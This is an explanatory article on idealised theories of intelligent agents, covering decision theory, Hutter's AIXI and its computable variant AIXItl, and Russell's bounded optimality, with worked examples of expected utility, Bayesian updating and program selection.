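# Idealised theories of intelligent agents: their use in AI design and as a definition of intelligence

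## What an idealised theory of agents is, and the five uses claimed for it

An idealised theory of agents is a formal account of how an agent would behave without some of the limits that real agents have. The agent may have unlimited time to calculate, a perfect memory, or settled preferences among all possible outcomes. The oldest such theory still in wide use is decision theory, which Daniel Bernoulli began in 1738 and Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed in the twentieth century. In artificial intelligence, the best-developed one is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formula for optimal behaviour in an unknown world. Its main rival, bounded optimality, defines the ideal agent as one that does as well as possible with limited time and computing power.

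No computer can run AIXI exactly, and no person has the complete preferences that decision theory assumes. Advocates of these idealised theories still claim five uses for them in AI research, from guiding the design of real systems to defining intelligence.

### Agents, environments and expected utility

A commuter who decides each morning between the bus and a bicycle illustrates the basic vocabulary. The commuter is the agent, the thing that receives information and acts. The environment is everything else that determines what happens next, including the traffic, the weather and the bus company. The agent takes an action a₁ (boards the bus), the environment returns a percept e₁ (the bus arrives ten minutes late), and the agent acts again. The record so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, is the history. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. "Take the bus unless it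 was late twice in the past week" is a policy because it specifies an action whatever has happened before.

Each percept includes a reward, a number for how well things are going. Here it might be 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

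The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite. If γ is 0.9, a policy that gets the commuter to work on time every day has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy that gives the commuter a four-in-five chance of being on time each day has a value of 8.

The E in the formula stands for expectation, which is calculated from probabilities. In most of these theories, a probability is a degree of belief. A commuter who is 90% confident that today's bus will be on time assigns that event a probability of 0.9, even though today's bus will run only once.

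Decision theorists start from an agent's preferences, which are a more general way than reward to describe what it aims at. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey of what economic ideas of rationality could offer AI, sets out the minimum conditions on these preferences. The agent must be able to compare any two alternatives and must not strictly prefer each to the other. Its preferences must also be transitive, so that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. These conditions guarantee at least one best choice in any finite set, and they allow the preferences to be represented by a utility function, which gives higher numbers to better alternatives.

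Under uncertainty, ranking the outcomes is not enough, because the theorist has to weigh one against another. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In Doyle's example, two outcomes have utilities 5 and 7 and probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. Suppose these outcomes are a late bus and a punctual one, and that cycling is certain to yield a utility of 6.5. The commuter should then take the bus. If the probability of a late bus rises to 0.3, the expected utility of taking the bus drops to 6.4 and the commuter should cycle. The theorist must average utility itself, not a quantity on which utility depends. As Doyle points out, a bicycle that fits the average rider perfectly is a poor fit for a population of tall adults and short children.

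The commuter need not do the sum to choose rationally. Doyle distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent reaches by calculating and comparing, from implicitly rational ones, which merely turn out to be the best available. Copying a better-informed neighbour can be rational in the second way. Decision theory is in this sense a theory of results, so two agents that work in entirely different ways can satisfy it equally well.

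### Idealisation and abstraction

A decision-theoretic description of the commuter omits nearly everything about a real person, and part of what remains is false. Philosophers of science distinguish between omitting things and saying false things. *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) recommends calling a description abstract if it leaves things out but is still literally true, and idealised if it attributes to a thing features that it clearly lacks, for the sake of simplicity. One model can be both in different respects. A simple model of evolution that tracks gene frequencies at a single location on the chromosome is abstract because it omits the rest of the organism, and idealised because it assumes an infinite population.

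Theories of agents also mix abstraction and idealisation. Describing a robot as something that turns a history into an action, without mentioning its motors or programming language, is abstraction. It is idealisation to suppose that the robot can work out the value of every possible policy before it moves, because this removes a limit that every real robot has. Godfrey-Smith warns against inferring, when a simplified description works well, that there is nothing more to the system. A researcher would make this mistake by concluding that the amount of computation an agent needs is a detail because the formula has no term for it.

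The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists fully rational agents beside frictionless planes as standard idealisations. It also reports the philosopher Ronald Laymon's view that scientists may apply conclusions about an ideal to real systems if the systems' behaviour gets closer to the ideal behaviour as the systems themselves get closer to the ideal. Ice with very little friction, for example, behaves much like ice with none. In some cases the condition fails, and the ideal system does things that no system close to it does.

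It is unclear whether agents meet Laymon's condition. Doyle mentions that chess players who search further can find a new threat, then a new benefit beyond it, and so change their minds repeatedly about the same move. Their choice of move need not get steadily closer to the ideal player's, even if their results improve on average. So a theorist who reasons from an ideal agent to a real one has to specify whether the agent's results or its choices are supposed to converge on the ideal.

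### Describing agents and setting a standard for them

Doyle also distinguishes two uses of a theory of rationality. It can be used descriptively, to provide concepts and mathematics for analysing how agents reason and act (for instance, to find when one method of inference does better than another), or normatively, as a standard that reasoning and action ought to meet. Doyle regards both uses as important to AI, but thinks the need for a standard grows with time. Early researchers wanted to capture surface phenomena and develop elementary techniques. Extending those first ideas requires a norm, since "only a normative theory can provide goals for deeper investigations".

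Doyle's criticism of logic as the sole norm gives this argument its force. Logic sorts inferences into sound and unsound, and by that test all sound inferences are equally good. A commuter with no other standard could miss the bus while deriving true but useless facts about the timetable. Even an exact description of this behaviour gives no grounds for calling it a failure. With a standard that counts a conclusion's usefulness and the time it takes to reach, researchers can ask how a reasoner might choose its inferences better. The argument seems right, but it shows only that some standard is needed, and Doyle admits that expected utility is just one candidate. Even famous economists who fully understand decision theory still dispute some of its prescriptions, and the mathematician John Milnor proved in 1954 that a list of intuitively desirable properties of rational decisions was inconsistent.

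Some philosophers also doubt that anyone should imitate the idealised agent. *The End of Decision Theory* holds that decision theory aims to describe how an idealised decider decides, which then helps to explain real behaviour. On this view, people should not imitate this decider, because much of what it does makes sense only given how it differs from them. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are simplifications made for the theorist's convenience, like treating a fluid as incompressible.

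One of Doyle's own examples shows how the ideal can mislead a limited agent. Suppose an agent can either calculate the best choice or flip a coin. With unlimited computing power, it should calculate. If the calculation would run past the deadline, and a late answer is worth no more than a wrong one, it should flip the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Herbert Simon had this kind of difficulty in mind in the 1950s, when he proposed replacing the perfect rationality of economic theory with one suited to the information and computing capacity that organisms have. Neither point refutes Doyle's claim about goals, since an unreachable standard can still rank the reachable options, but an agent that copies the ideal agent step by step may do worse by that standard.

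Another claimed use is prediction. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1982 that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals, and he called this a law that permits prediction of behaviour. Doyle objects that the principle ignores comparisons among goals and among ways of reaching them. For example, the bus and the bicycle both lead to the office, so Newell's principle does not determine which one the commuter will take. Decision theory uses preferences to make these comparisons. But apparently, for any history of behaviour, some set of preferences makes every action in it rational, so the theory yields a forecast only when the forecaster can fix the preferences in advance.

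### The five claims

The uses that advocates have in mind can be put as five claims, each of which could be false.

1. Shared formulation: researchers from different schools can state the problem of building an intelligent agent in the theory's terms, and can compare their results more easily because they do.
2. Design guide: engineers who start from the ideal and approximate it build better systems than they would without it.
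3. Clarifier of problems: the theory makes plain what is at stake in difficulties such as exploration versus exploitation, the choice between trying something new and relying on what has worked.
4. Predictor: theorems about the ideal agent give true information about powerful agents that nobody has yet built.
5. Definition: intelligence is, at least for scientific purposes, the quality that the ideal agent has to the highest degree.

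Versions of all five uses appear across two accounts of universal artificial intelligence, the theory built around AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) is by the theory's founder. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. Hutter also co-wrote the second, so the two present the views of one school, fourteen years apart.

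Hutter begins with the case for a shared formulation, arguing that the lack of agreement on what intelligence is has held up progress in AI. He compares the field to mathematics after Russell's paradox, before set theory gave mathematicians foundations they could agree on. Genewein and colleagues use the theory more modestly. They place human-level AI and systems that outperform large groups of human experts on one continuous scale, so they do not have to set an exact threshold for either. The claim that a shared formulation helps research would fail if researchers did equally well without one, or if this formulation left out the parts of the problem that trouble them most.

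Hutter recommends designing AI from the top down, starting with a general principle and then finding workable approximations of it. He adds that existing AI methods can count as approximations of his theory. This is a weaker point, because anyone can describe a finished system this way even if its builders never used the theory. Genewein and colleagues derive a "recipe" from AIXI, which is to train a very general predictor and then add explicit planning. They concede that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield instructions for building a modern engine.

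The same report gives a clear example of the claim that an idealised theory clarifies problems. AIXI explores when it expects the resulting knowledge to raise its long-run reward, and stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. But an agent with a built-in bonus for novelty can keep seeking new observations that are useless to it. A critic would have to show that this account is clear only because it assumes away the hard part, for example by giving the agent its starting probabilities.

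Prediction can mean either setting a limit on what agents can achieve or forecasting how they will behave. Genewein and colleagues hope to reduce uncertainty about superhuman systems by using the theoretical limit as an upper bound and extrapolating from today's systems below. Such a bound applies to every agent the theorem covers, whether or not the agent resembles AIXI. Forecasting behaviour is more demanding because real systems must approach the ideal in the relevant respect, which is Laymon's condition again. Hutter speculates about how AIXI might behave in human society, and calls the subject essentially unexplored.

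To define intelligence, Hutter adopts the informal idea that it is the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. He holds that the theory turns this idea into an exact measure on which AIXI scores highest. No algorithm can compute this measure. Genewein and colleagues rely on it for "formal grounding" but state that they do not use it literally. An opponent could attack the definition by showing that it ranks some agents in plainly the wrong order, or that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

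None of the five claims entails another. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any heat engine, and would do so even if engineers had learned nothing from it about valves. Two laboratories might describe their experiments in the language of agents, environments and rewards but reject the proposed definition of intelligence. An engineer might borrow a good idea from a theory whose forecasts are worthless. The standard of success also varies with the use, because, as Godfrey-Smith observes, a description can be far from the truth and still be a good idealisation for a given purpose. But a single fact can count against several claims. For instance, the choice of starting probabilities affects both what the ideal agent does and how the measure ranks real agents.

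## AIXI: a formula for optimal behaviour in an unknown world

AIXI combines a theory of learning, Solomonoff induction, with a theory of choice, which is to take the action with the highest expected reward. Solomonoff induction is a general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It supplies the probabilities that an agent in an unknown world needs to calculate expected reward. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) suggests that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than this combination.

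Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would not solve every problem in AI. A machine with that power could easily play perfect chess by searching every line of play. But computing power alone would not produce a machine that drives a car, because nobody has stated exactly what such a machine should compute. Hutter proposes AIXI as a formula for what it should compute.

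### Environments as programs

An agent that knew its environment could calculate the value of every policy and choose the best. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be generating its percepts. Each program reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each, so a percept can depend on everything the agent has done so far but not on what it does later. A program of a few lines might print a reward of 1 whenever the commuter takes the bus, and a much longer one might simulate the city's traffic. In another version of the theory, equivalent for most purposes, the programs compute probabilities for percepts instead of printing definite ones.

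Unlike most learning algorithms, AIXI does not assume that the agent returns to the same situations often enough to learn from repetition. The agent Hutter has in mind exchanges about 65,000 bits with its environment in each cycle and runs for about four billion cycles. There are roughly 2^65,536 possible exchanges, so the same one will hardly ever occur twice. The agent therefore has to find rules that hold across different situations, and these rules can be written as programs.

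The theory still assumes that some program generates the true environment, or at least its probabilities. This would follow if a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Genewein and colleagues describe that conjecture as widely but not universally accepted, since Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce.

### The universal prior and the reference machine

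Many programs fit any finite record. Legg (2008) gives the example of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 in *Machine Super Intelligence*. If these are the odd numbers, the next is 9, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) produces the same four numbers followed by 33. Nearly everyone expects 9 because the odd-number rule is simpler.

Solomonoff made this preference exact by giving each program q a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight equals the probability of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. The theory uses a programming language in which no valid program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. Legg compares a C program that prints 1s forever, which takes 28 characters, with one that prints the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long.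 At eight bits per character, the second program's weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^2,000. The universal prior therefore gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, but it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can express.

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a sequence by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that fit the data so far. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the method's expected total error is limited. If a computable process generates an infinite sequence of bits, and the shortest program for that process has K bits, then the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each bit is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35K. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, this limit is about 347, so the expected number of bits for which the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more is at most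 about 35,000.

The proof depends on the true process having a weight of about 2^(−K) from the start. The probability that the mixture of all programs gives to any data is therefore never less than about 2^(−K) times the true probability. This limits how much the mixture's predictions can differ, in total, from the true probabilities.

All of these lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language used to measure them. A rule that is short in one language may be long in another, so changing the reference machine changes the prior. The usual reason for ignoring this is that any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length. If the interpreter has c bits, the shortest program for any process grows by at most c bits, however much data the predictor has seen. An interpreter of 1,000 bits would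 add at most 347 to the bound on total error, and the average error per prediction would still go to zero.

This is a good argument about prediction in the long run, but it offers little reassurance about the first few thousand predictions, and Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. The argument is weaker still for agents, because a single bad action early on can lose an agent all its later reward, whereas a bad prediction is only one error. The choice of machine also affects how other agents' intelligence is scored under the theory.

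### A worked example

Suppose the environment must be one of three programs, which are 3, 4 and 5 bits long. The agent can take action a or action b, and after either action it sees a light and receives a reward.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Share of total | Reward for a | Reward for b | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 4/7 | 0 | 0.5 | red |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 2/7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | green |
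| 3 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/7 | 0 | 0.5 | green |

The weights add up to 7/32, and dividing each weight by this total gives its share. If only the next reward counts, action a has an expected reward of 2/7 × 0.9, or about 0.26, because it gives a reward only under program 2. Action b gives a reward of 0.5 under every program, so AIXI picks b.

The light then turns green. Program 1 predicted red, so AIXI removes it. The remaining weights, 1/16 and 1/32, become shares of 2/3 and 1/3. Action a now has an expected reward of 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, and AIXI switches to it. AIXI has never tried a, but it learned about a from the colour of the light, which was evidence about which program is running.

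Deleting the refuted programs is a special case of Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis. Legg illustrates the general case with a coin that may be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, each with a starting probability of 1/3. After four heads in a row, the coin is double-headed with probability 16/17 and fair with probability 1/17, so the probability of another head is 33/34.

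### Planning and the full formula

An agent with more than one cycle left also has to consider what it will know later. Suppose AIXI has two cycles left in the example. If it starts with b, it gets 0.5. With probability 4/7 it then sees a red light and picks b again, for another 0.5. With probability 3/7 it sees a green light and picks a, with an expected reward of 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.5 + 3/7 × 0.6, or about 1.04. If it starts with a, it gets 0.26 on average, but the reward and the light together reveal which program is running. It can then make the best choice in the second cycle, worth about 0.61 on average, for a total of 0.87. AIXI therefore starts with b.

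Fixing both actions in advance would yield at most 1.0, from choosing b twice. The agent gains the extra 0.04 by waiting for the light before making its second choice. The planning calculation therefore has to alternate between averaging over what the environment might do, which the agent does not control, and taking the maximum over the actions the agent can choose. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

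AIXI applies expectimax to all programs at once. In cycle k, it takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum includes only the programs q that print the percepts e₁…eₘ when they receive the actions a₁…aₘ. The symbols have the following meanings:

- k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle that the agent takes into account.
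- aₖ, eₖ and rₖ are the action, the percept and the reward in cycle k.
- Σ(eₖ) is a sum over all possible percepts in cycle k.
- max(aₖ₊₁) is the largest value that any action in cycle k + 1 can achieve, and argmax(aₖ) is the action in cycle k that achieves the largest value.
- ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits on the reference machine.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the universal prior's weight for one complete history, past and future. Hutter writes it as the Greek letter ξ (xi), which gives AIXI its name. The agent learns through this sum, because a program that contradicts the actual past contributes nothing to it. The bracket contains the reward that the agent would collect in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from the last cycle to the present one. The formula does not scale the weights to sum to one, because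 dividing every action's value by the same total would not change which action is best.

Hutter regards the choice of the cut-off m as the only significant arbitrary element. Legg's version replaces the cut-off with discounting, which still requires a choice of how much to discount future rewards. Legg compares an agent that earns a reward of 0.5 in every cycle with one that earns 0.1 per cycle for the first 90 cycles, while it learns, and 1 per cycle after that. With a constant discount factor, the second agent has the higher value only if the factor is above about 0.991.

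### What the theorems prove

Solomonoff's guarantee extends to AIXI's predictions. In any computable environment, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its next percept converge to the true ones along the sequence of actions it takes. Hutter points out that to choose well, an agent must also be right about the actions it does not take. An agent that always picked action b could predict the results of b perfectly and remain badly wrong about action a, which can lead it to explore too little.

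AIXI also achieves the highest possible expected reward under its own prior. This follows directly from its formula, which selects the actions that maximise that reward. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Hutter compares AIXI with the standard Bayesian strategy for playing slot machines with unknown odds, which many regard as optimal even though it assumes a particular prior over the odds. But an agent with any other prior, however odd, could also maximise expected reward under that prior. The result gives someone a reason to regard AIXI as ideal only if they already accept the universal prior as a sensible starting point.

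AIXI does not do best in every environment. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and action 1 leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two actions have the opposite effects. An agent that knew which environment it was in would always reach heaven, but one that did not know would have to guess, however intelligent it was, because it could find out only by acting. Either action leads to hell in one of the two environments.

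Even when mistakes are reversible, acting can be far harder than predicting. When a fixed rule determines a sequence, another of Hutter's bounds limits a universal predictor's expected errors to at most about 1.4 per bit of the rule, or 28 for a 20-bit rule. An agent trying to open a safe that opens for only one of about a million combinations, each of which also takes 20 bits to describe, may need close to a million attempts, because each failure rules out only one combination. In general, the number of errors an agent makes can grow exponentially with the length of the environment's program.

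Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg points out that many agents may have this property, and that it does not rule out all of them usually performing poorly. A more informative theorem applies to restricted classes of environments. If some agent can eventually do as well as an optimal agent that knows the environment, in every environment in a class, then so can an agent that plans as AIXI does but confines its prior to that class. Suitable classes include prediction tasks and repeated games. The theorem does not cover AIXI itself, because the class of all computable environments contains both versions of heaven and hell. In 2003 Hutter claimed that AIXI is universally optimal, using the words "We expect", but did not state this as a theorem.

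### Why no computer can run AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can compute AIXI's choices, whatever the reference machine. If one could, a programmer could use it to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does anything else. This environment is itself a program, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. In this environment, AIXI would receive no reward and would learn to predict this, so the value it expects, on a scale from 0 to 1, would eventually fall below w. But everything AIXI observed would be consistent with the environment's program, so that program's weight would still be at least w. Under that program, deviating would give a reward of 1 forever, so the expected value of deviating would be at least w. An agent that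 maximises expected reward would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it was following AIXI's policy.

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No general procedure can identify them in advance, so AIXI has to include them, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines two ways to interpret the missing probability, either as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward or as ignorance about what comes next.

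The interpretation of the missing probability can change what the agent should do. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the safe action has a value of 1. Always taking the risky action has a value of 2/3 if the missing probability means death, but 2 if the theorist rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

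Incomputability comes in degrees, and Leike and Hutter ask how far AIXI is from being computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can print a series of guesses that converges on the right answer. The user can stop the program at any time and take the latest guess, but cannot know how close it is. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, since otherwise it "would be useless to guide practical research".

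AIXI as Hutter first defined it is not limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Estimates of 0.4999 and 0.5001 might be converging on a tie or on a very small difference, and no finite amount of calculation is guaranteed to show which. The other reason is that the original definition for an infinite lifetime counts only futures in which the environment never stops. Leike and Hutter fix both problems by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting every reward the agent receives before the environment stops. The resulting agent is limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

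This makes AIXI a possible target for approximation, but does not establish how good any particular approximation is. Leike and Hutter also show that a near-optimal policy is fully computable if the agent knows its environment, the environment never stops and the discounting is computable. So the incomputability comes mainly from AIXI's uncertainty over all possible programs rather than from planning itself.

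### AIXItl, a computable version

Hutter's own computable substitute is AIXItl, an agent that does at least as well, by a particular standard, as any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps to choose an action. Each candidate program has to output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. To prevent boasting, AIXItl accepts only candidates for which there is a mathematical proof that they never overestimate this reward. It works as follows:

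1. Before it starts, AIXItl generates every string of symbols up to a fixed proof length P and checks which of them are valid proofs of this kind.
2. It keeps the programs that these proofs cover and discards any longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, observes the result and repeats the last two steps.

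AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. A length limit of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, would allow about 10^301 candidate programs, and AIXItl might have to run all of them before every action. The initial search for proofs takes time of the order of P² × 2^P, which is usually far longer than a cycle because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

AIXItl is also guaranteed to match only the programs that can justify their choices with high, provably honest estimates. A program might act very well but have no short proof that its estimates are honest, or need an unreasonable amount of time to produce a good estimate. Hutter acknowledges that the construction seems to move the problem of AI to a different level, but argues that it reduces the problem to "(mere) computational questions".

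That "mere" is accurate only if we count the experience AIXI needs and ignore the calculation. Hutter gives the example of an encrypted message whose key is the product of two large prime numbers. AIXI needs almost no further experience to read the message, because a very short program can find the primes by trying every possibility. The program would take an extremely long time to finish, but AIXI's formula doesn't take computing time into account.

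## Bounded optimality: putting the cost of thinking into the ideal

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began to develop an ideal that does take computing time into account. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalls looking for a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution" and settling on bounded optimality. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them performs at least as well as all the others, and AI researchers should aim for such a program.

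The idea grew out of Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon pointed out that exact calculation in chess would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He proposed that people satisfice, meaning they consider options until they find one that meets a preset aspiration level. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has three stars and breakfast. The traveller would reject an excellent $100 room six miles away, and might end up in a barely adequate one at the top of the price range.

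Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), accept that satisficing describes many real decision makers, but object that Simon's work produced no general account of how a limited agent ought to operate. Theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they did not compare satisficing with entirely different designs.

### Four notions of rationality

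Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that researchers might try to give an AI system:

- Perfect rationality: at every instant, the agent takes the action that maximises its expected utility, given what it has observed so far.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually returns the action that would have been rational when it began to deliberate.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a series of computations and the action they lead to, counting the cost of the computations.
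- Bounded optimality: the agent's program does at least as well as any other program that its machine could run.

They reject perfect rationality because calculation takes time, so no agent can achieve it in a non-trivial environment. It might still be the right standard, since philosophers dispute how far "ought implies can", the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, applies to rationality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that a theorist may dismiss human limitations as irrelevant to how people ought to reason. Russell argues, more practically, that a field that aims to build utility maximisers will get nowhere when nobody can maximise utility even in chess.

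Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If unbounded players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. But Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

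Calculative rationality is the property that AI researchers had mostly pursued. A calculatively rational chess program picks the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. In a tournament it would lose on time, so its behaviour would be nothing like that of a perfect player. (AIXI falls short even of calculative rationality, since no program can compute its choices.)

Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality, takes into account the time an agent spends thinking. A chess program with metalevel rationality would examine whichever lines of play led it to the best move within the time limit. But it would first have to work out which lines those were, and Russell and Subramanian point out that this problem is often harder than choosing the move.

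### The regress

Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first, the options are amounts to save. But deliberation takes effort, so a fuller description of the problem includes ways of deciding on an amount. Choosing among those ways also takes effort, so the description should include ways of making that choice, and so on without end. Each addition seems as justified as the one before, yet the problem soon no longer resembles one that a person with limited time could face.

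The statistician Leonard Savage worried about a similar problem in 1967. Standard decision theory requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether this would "entail paradox", as he suspected but could not prove (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

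Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the designer compares whole programs. A program's score reflects all the time it spends thinking, including time spent deciding what to think about. The agent does not have to justify its program before running it. It may still reason a little about its own reasoning if this improves its results, for instance by limiting how far ahead it looks in chess.

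The drawback of bounded optimality is that it does not classify individual actions as rational or irrational. Russell accepts this, and holds that for a bounded system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense". Thorstad disagrees. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5 cents. Leaving quick guesses like this unchecked may usually be sensible, but Thorstad maintains that the belief is still irrational. He would assess actions, methods of deliberation and ways of choosing a method separately, each by its own expected utility. The two views are compatible for AI design, because an engineer can choose a chess program for its average results and still call one of its moves a blunder.

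### The formal definition

Russell and Subramanian divide an agent into a machine M and a program l. In each time step, the machine carries out a finite number of the program's instructions and outputs an action. If the program has not yet decided what to do, the action may be null, and the environment changes while the program continues to run.

Running l on M therefore produces a policy, but M can produce only some policies, which Russell and Subramanian call feasible. Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability. A policy is computable if some program eventually gives the right action after every history, but it is feasible for M only if some program running on M gives the right action at the right time.

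The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax(l ∈ L) V(l, M, **E**)

where L is the set of all programs that M can run, and V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of running l on M in a class of environments **E**. The designer supplies the probability of each environment in the class, as well as the utility function, which the program itself need not contain. Perfect rationality has the same form, except that the maximum is over all policies, feasible or not.

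A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs for it has about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs would have the best average score at tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters, but Russell and Subramanian had not identified one.

### A worked example

Suppose a program must choose a route for a waiting taxi, and each second of delay reduces utility by 0.03. It can apply a rule of thumb, search the road map, or do one and then the other. A method's quality is the expected utility of taking the route it selects if there were no delay.

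| Program | Quality | Time | Value | Time on a machine four times faster | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0.80 | 1 s | 0.77 | 0.25 s | 0.79 |
| Search | 0.95 | 8 s | 0.71 | 2 s | 0.89 |
| Rule, then search | 0.95 | 9 s | 0.68 | 2.25 s | 0.88 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that, when each second of running time lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program of this kind is the single method with the highest quality after that deduction. This is the rule of thumb on the original machine and search on the faster one, with the change at 1.4 times the original speed. A perfectly rational agent would score at least 0.95 on either machine, because it would immediately give the search's answer or a better one.

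Running both methods is wasteful here, but it can be best when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose delay does not reduce an answer's value before the deadline, which is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. At the deadline, the program must give the best answer it has. On the original machine, the rule alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, and search alone has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Running the rule and then search gives 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.74.

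Russell and Subramanian found a similar advantage when they simulated a machine that had to read the postcode on each letter before the next arrived. The machine could choose from 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones read more accurately. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. They assumed the relation between time and accuracy instead of measuring it, so the 7% does not predict the gain in a real sorting office.

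### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Exact bounded optimality is fragile because, as the taxi example shows, a modest increase in speed can change which program is best. Computer scientists have the same trouble with ordinary algorithms and deal with it by ignoring constant factors. They regard a sorting method that takes time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of items, as an advance on one that takes time proportional to n², but they don't regard replacing one instruction with a slightly faster one as an advance.

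Russell and Subramanian introduced asymptotic bounded optimality to allow the same tolerance, in the hope of proving more general results. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n measures the environment's complexity, V* is a program's lowest value across all environments of that complexity, and kM is a version of the machine that is k times faster. The program therefore needs its speed to increase by at most a fixed factor to match any other program.

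Suppose the taxi program could use only the rule or search, and n is the number of junctions on the map. If search always took 8 seconds, running it on a machine a third faster would raise its value to 0.77, equal to the rule's value on the original machine, so search would pass. If search time instead doubled with each added junction while the rule still took one second, no fixed increase in speed would be enough, and search would fail.

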